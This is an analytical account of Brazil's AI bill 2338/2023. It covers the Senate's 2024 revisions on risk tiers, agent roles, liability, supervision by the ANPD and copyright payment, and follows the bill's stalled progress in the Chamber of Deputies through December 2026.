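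The platform worker in Estela Aranha's example keeps most of what Aranha wanted, because software that manages workers is still high risk. Senator Humberto Costa still wanted firmer protection, and complained on 5 December that workers could be removed from an app without learning why. The borrower who was refused credit has lost more, because if credit scoring is not high risk, the borrower must rely on other laws. The main one is the LGPD, which allows people to request a review of fully automated decisions about their credit profile.

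### Three kinds of agent and a rule for large models

Article 4 replaces the 2023 bill's supplier and operator with three roles. A developer builds a system or commissions one, a distributor makes it available for others to use, and a deployer (*aplicador*) uses it in its own name or for its own benefit. In the cancer example from the 2023 hearing, the startup that adapts a language model is a developer and the clinic is a deployer. A reseller that only passed the product on would be a distributor.

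Some senators wanted a firm's role to change only when it substantially altered a system, not when it used the system for a new purpose. Gomes refused because a new purpose can change the risk by itself. A clinic that used a general writing assistant to rank patients could therefore take on a developer's duties without changing the code.

The 2023 bill only required suppliers of general-purpose systems to state the intended uses. The approved text defines both general-purpose and generative AI, and Article 30 imposes duties on developers whose systems carry "systemic risk". Following amendments by Senator Alessandro Vieira, these developers must prepare technical documentation and clear instructions so that firms further down the supply chain understand how the system works.

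Such a rule would help the startup, which would have had to negotiate for this information in 2023. The startup can also ask other agents for what it needs to complete its own impact assessment, although trade secrets again limit what it can obtain.

It is uncertain how many developers Article 30 will reach. Batista (2025), in *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023*, quotes the definition of systemic risk as potential adverse effects of general-purpose and generative AI with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. The definition sets no threshold of computing power, users or capability, so a developer could plausibly deny that its model qualifies until a regulator rules otherwise.

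In December, Gomes also deleted a broader duty that would have required every developer of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before selling a system. He gave freedom of expression as the reason, but the deleted article also covered risks to other fundamental rights and to the environment, so he could have removed the words on information and kept the rest. Costa objected that the dispute over "fake news" was irrelevant because the duty applied to those who make a system, not those who spread its output.

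### Liability returns to existing law

The approved text drops Pacheco's special regime of strict liability for high-risk systems and presumed fault for the rest. According to a Senado Federal document that reproduces Article 35, the Consumer Protection Code continues to govern harm in consumer relations. Article 36 applies the Civil Code and special legislation to other cases, and requires courts to consider the system's autonomy, its risk and the kind of agent involved. Under Article 37, the judge must reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position or the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult.

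Little changes for the cancer patient at a private clinic, who can usually rely on consumer law. The job applicant whom a screening program wrongly rejects is worse off. The applicant must now persuade a judge either that the program created more than ordinary risk, which triggers strict liability under the Civil Code, or that the employer should have to disprove its fault. Both arguments are reasonable, but the applicant cannot know before suing whether either will succeed.

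The consumer group Idec (2024) had pressed for the opposite change in its comments on the April text. It asked for strict and joint liability for all AI systems, and criticised the draft for reserving the more protective rule for high-risk ones. Joint liability would have allowed a victim to claim the whole loss from any company in the chain, which is an advantage when the victim cannot tell whether the model, the adaptation or the user caused the error. The approved text is closer to the position of Rollo, who had asked in 2023 why existing law was not enough.

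There is no known comment by Souza on Articles 35 to 37. The articles do not allow a robot to be treated as a legal person responsible for its own acts. Every agent the bill defines is a human being or an existing kind of legal entity.

### The SIA and the ANPD

The 2023 bill left the choice of supervisor to the executive. Article 45 of the approved text creates the SIA, a national system that the ANPD coordinates. The system's other members are the sector regulators, a council for cooperation among regulators and a committee of scientists and other specialists.

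According to Zanatta and Rielli, businesses in several sectors had wanted to avoid a powerful new agency. Gomes abandoned the single central authority around July. The new arrangement leaves the Central Bank in charge of banks and the health regulator in charge of medical products. The ANPD issues general rules under Article 46 and regulates whatever no other agency does, which could include recruitment software. For this reason, Palma (2025) calls it the "residual regulator" in *Nota tecnica Sistema nacional de governanca e regulacao de IA*.

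Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus thought even this gave the ANPD too much power and asked Gomes to remove its residual role. Gomes kept the role but clarified that it applies only where no sector authority exists. He also rejected a request to give business confederations seats in the SIA, because the SIA's purpose was to coordinate public bodies.

The design gives every sector a regulator and names an enforcer for the law, which addresses the concerns Aranha and Fabrício da Mota Alves raised in 2022. But a company that works across sectors, such as one that sells the same system to banks and hospitals, may now face different demands from each regulator, and the ANPD's power to coordinate them will matter more than its own rules.

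### Copyright and payment for training data

Article 42 of the 2023 bill allowed text and data mining on certain conditions and did not mention payment. The approved text sets detailed rules in Articles 62 to 66. A developer must publish a summary of the protected works it used. Rights holders can forbid uses that conflict with their interests, and can still claim damages if the training has already taken place. Anyone who uses protected works to train or develop AI must pay the rights holders, who may negotiate collectively. Only rights holders resident in Brazil qualify for payment, and the amount must take into account the AI company's size and the effects on competition.

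Research bodies, libraries, museums, archives and educational institutions are exempt from these rules if they obtained the works lawfully, have no commercial purpose and use only what they need.

Artists did much to bring this about. The singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat spoke at the committee's hearing on 3 July, and by December Milton Nascimento, Caetano Veloso, Fernanda Torres and dozens of others had signed a letter supporting Gomes's report. Costa made an economic argument, comparing creative work to the iron a metal industry needs and saying that AI companies should not get their raw material for free.

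Rogério wanted the whole subject removed from the bill because he considered it too complex. Gomes kept it but adjusted the wording in response to amendments from Rogério and four other senators. Rogério had a point about complexity, since a model may learn from millions of works and the bill does not explain how to measure what one illustrator's drawings contributed. Collective negotiation may produce a workable tariff, though the illustrator's share could be tiny.

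### Lighter duties and their critics

Industry won its clearest victory on employment. At the CNI's request, Gomes removed rules to limit mass layoffs and a right for workers to take part in impact assessments. The bill still instructs the authorities to draw up guidelines with the Ministry of Labour on training, collective bargaining and the risk of job losses. Rogério, who wanted these provisions deleted as well, argued that they created bureaucracy and would discourage companies from adopting AI. Gomes told critics on the other side that the text gave minimum guarantees and that the executive should develop them.

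In its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), Data Privacy Brasil regretted these losses, citing the Constitution's promise to protect workers from automation. But it supported the report because the text kept the risk-based approach and aimed to balance innovation and rights. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, Febraban, Fiesp (the São Paulo industry federation) and CNSaúde (the private health confederation) also supported it, while the CNI signalled general agreement with some recommendations. Rights groups had reason to accept the deal because they would have lost the bans and the copyright rules as well if the committee had failed to vote again.

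ITS Rio made a more detailed case for a different kind of law in the technical note it sent to Gomes's office on 8 May. It objected that even systems outside the top two tiers faced more than twenty obligations, and cited a European estimate that high-risk rules consume 4–5% of available investment. The institute argued that large companies can spread such costs, while successful startups have an incentive to sell themselves to a large company. It wanted the law built around competition, risk control and innovation, with each sector periodically using evidence to grade risks.

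The argument about startups is serious, but under the proposed remedy, people harmed in a sector would have no high-risk rules to rely on until that sector had collected its evidence. Gomes kept the tiers and partly addressed the concern by letting regulators update the list.

The institute also asked for small firms and startups to have priority access to regulatory sandboxes, and the approved text grants this. It asked the Senate to exempt systems on the market that serve only scientific research, but the Senate exempted research and testing only before a system reaches the market.

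### What became of Souza's points

The ITS Rio note names no author or signatory, so its proposals cannot be attributed to Souza, even though he helped found the institute. The procedural record does not list him at any of the committee's 2024 hearings; Ronaldo Lemos spoke for ITS Rio at the hearing on self-regulation on 4 September. Senado Federal's *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2024) lists fourteen speakers at the Senate's plenary debate in June, and Souza is not among them. No column or interview has been found in which he discusses the Senate's 2024 text. That text can therefore be fairly compared only with what he had said for Abranet the year before.

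The Senate went furthest in addressing his doubts about the two categories of agent, adding a third. The new definitions distinguish between firms that build, distribute and use a system. He had also mentioned those who train, customise or maintain one, but they still have no separate roles. Rollo had asked for a developer category at the same hearing, and the European Union's AI Act also has more than two roles, so the change had several possible origins.

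The Senate partly answered Souza's question about foundation models. The bill now covers their developers and gives them some duties towards the firms that build on their models, but their main duties depend on a vague test of systemic risk.

The Senate kept the term "affected person", which Souza had criticised. His premise that AI would soon be everywhere fits the new division of rights fairly well, since a right to an explanation from every system would become harder to honour as systems multiplied. Gomes, however, did not give that as his reason for the division.

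Souza had also asked the three branches of government to coordinate and Brazil to bring its own position to international talks. The SIA coordinates regulators but does not include Congress or the courts. Article 46 assigns the ANPD to represent Brazil in international AI bodies.

Souza had called for a deeper discussion of Article 42, on copyright, and the Senate held one. The resulting text is far from the Japanese approach he had described without endorsing, because a commercial developer's obligations to an illustrator begin with training.

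## The bill in the Chamber of Deputies, 2025 and 2026

The Chamber of Deputies gave the Senate's text to a special committee, which started work in May 2025. Such a committee examines a bill in place of several permanent committees and reports to the full Chamber. Its chair was Luísa Canziani, whose short list of principles the Chamber had approved as an AI law in 2021, and its rapporteur was Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the Progressistas party.

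Article 65 of the Constitution gives the Chamber three choices. If it approves the Senate's text unchanged, the bill goes to the president to sign or veto. If it rejects the text, the bill fails. If it amends the text, the bill returns to the Senate, which votes only on the changes. Under its own rules, the Senate cannot rewrite those changes. It treats a full substitute text as a series of amendments, so senators can accept some parts and restore their own wording elsewhere.

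If the Chamber put credit scoring back on the high-risk list, the Senate could accept the change or restore its own list, but it could not write a compromise covering only the largest banks. The Senate therefore makes the final decision in Congress, and a deputy who wants a change to survive needs senators to support it.

### The missed deadlines of 2026

The committee held hearings in 2025, and observers expected it to vote in May 2026. In early June, Speaker Hugo Motta was still aiming for a committee vote by the 9th and a floor vote by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026).

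On 9 June Motta ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported three reasons: Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the Chamber's agenda, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. The unfinished report was reason enough to delay, since deputies had no text to vote on. But the talks may matter more in the long run, because senators could undo any changes the Chamber made without their agreement.

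By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described the result as a regulatory vacuum for companies. That is too strong, because the LGPD, the Civil Code and consumer law still apply to AI. Companies also had to adapt at once to the electoral court's strict requirements for the 2026 campaign, as Startupi pointed out. But they lacked a general law defining which of their systems counted as high risk.

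On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Attached bills move through the Chamber together, so Ribeiro has to address all of them in his report and can borrow from any.

Other AI bills were moving separately. In June the Chamber's science and technology committee approved one on the rights of consumers who deal with AI. It includes audits against algorithmic discrimination and a right to human review of automated decisions, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). That bill could restore some of the protection that refused borrowers lost when the Senate removed credit scoring from the high-risk list. It could also leave companies with two overlapping sets of rules on the same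 decision.

### Bill 6237/2025 and the choice of supervisor

In December 2025 the federal government sent Congress Bill 6237/2025, on the institutions that would govern AI. The Senate had already designed such a system, the SIA, and chosen the ANPD to coordinate it, but this was a problem because the proposal had come from the Senate rather than the executive.

Under Article 61 of the Constitution, only the president may introduce bills that create bodies within the executive branch, and the Supreme Federal Court has applied the same principle to laws that give existing bodies new duties. A senator introduced Bill 2338/2023, so a company fined by the ANPD could argue that the articles behind the fine were void from the start. The court has held that the president's signature does not cure this kind of defect.

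If that challenge succeeded, the bans and the high-risk duties could remain law even though the system for enforcing them was struck down. Brazil would then have the problem Fabrício da Mota Alves warned of in 2022, a law with nobody to enforce it. A bill from the president avoids this problem.

The separate bill creates a smaller timing problem. Congress could pass only the main bill, which would impose duties before a supervisor was securely in place, or only the government's bill, which would leave the supervisor with little to enforce. Ribeiro could combine the two in one substitute text, though a challenger might still argue that the resulting law had started in the Senate.

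The two bills also reopen the Senate's dispute over how much power the ANPD should have. Since 2024 the government has turned the ANPD from an authority into a regulatory agency, which makes it a stronger candidate for that power. The government's scheme also involves a Committee for AI Regulation and Innovation (CRIA).

The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, or CGI.br, which brings together government, business, researchers and civil society, supports the ANPD as coordinator and favours a decentralised system that accounts for differences between sectors. In its comments on Bill 6237/2025 it also offered to join CRIA. Its position on governance therefore partly concerns its own future role, although it has long experience of bringing these groups together.

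### The Steering Committee's proposals

In November 2025, CGI.br asked the Chamber to keep and strengthen the bill's risk tiers and transparency rules. In March 2026, it followed with a technical note proposing changes to particular articles.

| Subject | Approved Senate text | CGI.br's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary risk assessment (Article 12) | Optional, with benefits for those who do it | Compulsory, but simpler where regulators allow |
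| Sexual images (Article 13) | Bans systems meant to produce or spread sexual abuse material involving children | Also ban systems meant to produce or spread nude or sexual images of anyone without express consent |
| Other harmful deepfakes | Not on the high-risk list | Consider adding them |
| New high-risk uses (Articles 15 and 16) | Regulators may add them | Keep this power, with public participation and time for firms to adapt |
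| AI that moderates or recommends online content (Article 77) | Left to separate legislation | Delete the article |

The first proposal concerns the logic of the bill. Risk-based regulation relies on companies to identify and manage the risks of their own products, so the state does not have to inspect every one. CGI.br argues that it makes no sense to give companies this job and then excuse them from it. A firm that never checks its product against the lists may not realise that the product is high risk, or even banned.

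The check can be short. A company would compare what its system does with the uses listed in the law, perhaps on a form from the regulator. The note contrasts this with the much fuller algorithmic impact assessment and cites the European Union's AI Act. Under that act, a provider who believes its product is not high risk, even though it falls in a listed high-risk area, must document the reasons before selling it.

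This is a good argument, and the change would restore the written record that the Senate gave up in 2024. But the proposed wording has a flaw, because it places the duty on the "AI agent", a term that covers developers, distributors and users. Read literally, it would require a bakery that bought software to predict bread sales to assess that software even if the developer had already done so. CGI.br would let regulators simplify the assessment for small firms and low-impact systems, but it would be simpler to state in the law that one assessment by the developer is enough unless someone changes the system or its purpose.

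The proposed ban on sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos, responds to a gap in the approved text, which would protect children but has no equivalent protection for adults. CGI.br cites research in which women make up more than 90% of the targets. It also cites a 2025 survey by SaferNet Brasil, an online safety group, that found 16 cases in schools across ten states, with 72 victims.

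This part of Article 13 would ban only systems "with the purpose" of producing such material, which limits what the ban would achieve. The note does not address this wording. It clearly covers an app that advertises its ability to undress people in photographs, but not a general image generator, even if thousands of its users make the same pictures with it. To cover general generators, Congress would have to add a duty to prevent foreseeable misuse, similar to the one Eduardo Gomes deleted for generative AI in December 2024.

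Senator Marcos Rogério had added Article 77, the most political of the five subjects, to keep regulators away from online speech. CGI.br replies that moderation systems can also harm free expression, for example by wrongly removing lawful posts, so a law that protects this right should not stop the regulator from acting on those systems. It accepts that any rules would have to be consistent with the Marco Civil and future laws on platforms.

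Deleting the article would remove the clearest obstacle, but the Senate also struck out the integrity of information and threats to democracy as grounds for adding high-risk uses. To list a recommendation algorithm as high-risk, a regulator would have to justify it on the remaining criteria, such as harm to fundamental rights. It might succeed with a system that discriminates against certain users, but it would have more difficulty with one that spreads false claims about an election.

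### The dispute over the cost of compliance

ITS Rio and business groups had objected that earlier drafts burdened companies whose products posed little danger. CGI.br notes that under the approved text, a company whose system is not high-risk, generative or general-purpose has only a few simple duties, many of which other laws already require. The bill also directs regulators to ease the rules for small companies, startups and research bodies, even when their systems are high-risk.

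The two accounts concern different drafts, and the Senate removed many general duties in between. CGI.br is therefore right that the old complaint no longer fits ordinary, low-risk products, though it is more valid for a startup in a high-risk field. The firm that adapts a language model to rank cancer patients would still need an impact assessment, and how much relief it gets depends on rules that regulators have not yet written.

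Ribeiro has mostly described this problem as one of speed. In Lisbon in June he called for a "living law" (PB Agora, *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA*, 2026). At a business conference in Brasília on 11 November he said that ordinary legislation cannot keep up with technology and that governance needs flexible mechanisms for frequent updates. He also said that people must not delegate their responsibilities to machines, and that leaders of large AI companies were themselves worried about losing control of the technology (Borges, *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro*, 2026).

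A law that is easy to update can become stricter or looser. Ribeiro's speeches are compatible with two flexible approaches. The Senate's open list of high-risk uses is already flexible, and it mainly favours protection because regulators can add to it. A short law that left most duties to later regulation would also be flexible, but people affected by AI would have few definite rights until regulators acted.

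The rapporteur's critics expect the looser version. Humberto Ribeiro, director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil, accused him of hollowing out AI regulation while securing tax breaks for big technology companies and holding up a bill on competition in digital markets. Prado (2026), in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*, added that the rapporteur had visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip. He was also rapporteur of the data centre incentives known as Redata, which the government had expected to cost R$7.2 billion in lost tax between 2026 and 2028.

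These facts show that the rapporteur is sympathetic to investment in the sector, which is a reason to read his report closely, but they are not enough to predict what it will contain. A rapporteur on AI has good reason to meet AI companies, and the government itself proposed Redata. According to Sobreira (2026), in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*, he also refused in June to put the data centre incentives into the AI bill. That decision at least meant that deputies did not have to accept one to get the other.

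### Copyright and liability

On 3 August, Congress's advisory Council on Social Communication held a debate on what the bill would mean for journalism and copyright. The council's president, Patrícia Blanco, said it was still waiting for the special committee's report. Sérgio Branco, a co-founder and director of ITS Rio, argued that developers should be open about the data they train on. He wanted this transparency to serve the governance of communication as well as copyright holders, as Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) reported.

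The distinction affects what a company would have to publish. An illustrator needs to know whether a model was trained on her drawings, while a newspaper reader who asks a chatbot about a strike needs to know whether its training relied on professional reporting or anonymous posts. The approved text requires a summary of the protected works used, which helps the illustrator more than the reader.

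Branco also warned against requirements that would discourage companies from developing models in Brazil. This concern could easily apply to the Senate's payment rule, although the rule already takes company size into account. CGI.br accepts that more detailed copyright rules can come later, but thinks the AI law must at least set out the basic rights and duties. It therefore disagrees with Rogério, who had wanted to leave copyright out of the law entirely.

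It is unclear whether Souza himself has commented on the bill since 2025, and Branco's remarks are not evidence of his view.

The Chamber has to decide whether to keep the Senate's return to existing law on liability or move towards the stricter rules Idec wanted. Motta said in June that it was possible to combine freedom with "a type of accountability", which is too general to show which he prefers.

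This choice is unusually important because the Senate cannot reopen the liability articles if the Chamber leaves them unchanged. The job applicant rejected by a screening program would then stay in the weaker position that the Senate's text created. If the Chamber restores strict liability for high-risk systems, senators must choose between that and their own text.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

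As of 5 December 2026, the bill is still in the Chamber. No report by Ribeiro has been found, nor any record of a committee or floor vote. On 3 December he spoke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about the legal aspects of AI, according to PB Agora's *Nos EUA, Aguinaldo Ribeiro defende Brasil como referência no cenário global* (2026).

The day before, Motta had announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess. *Câmara fará esforço concentrado nas três semanas que antecedem o recesso* (Câmara dos Deputados) quotes him on pending bills in general and on the 2027 budget, with no mention of AI. The same day, the Chamber approved an urgency procedure that lets sixteen bills go straight to the floor. The examples in *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* (Grandi, 2026) include the taxation of data centre services and police access to platform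 users' data, but not Bill 2338/2023.

The government also does not seem to have made the bill its top priority. According to Verenicz (2026), in *Lula corre contra o tempo para aprovar projetos*, in November it was concentrating on online betting, the Desenrola debt relief programme and the regulation of big technology companies. The last probably refers to the competition bill.

The recess is due to begin on 23 December. The bill can become law before then only if the Chamber accepts the Senate's text unchanged, or if both houses vote on an amended version within days of each other. The second course would leave almost no time between the publication of Ribeiro's text and the final vote, and CGI.br has asked the Chamber to give people a reasonable period to study the text.

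The newly elected deputies take office on 1 February 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, special committees end with the legislature, so the new Chamber would have to set up another one or take the bill directly to the floor. Bill 2338/2023 would survive because it came from the Senate, and Bill 6237/2025 because it came from the executive. Verenicz expects the new Congress to be further to the right. In the Senate, right-wing parties pushed hardest to take social media algorithms out of the bill, so CGI.br's proposal to delete Article 77 may have fewer supporters in 2027.
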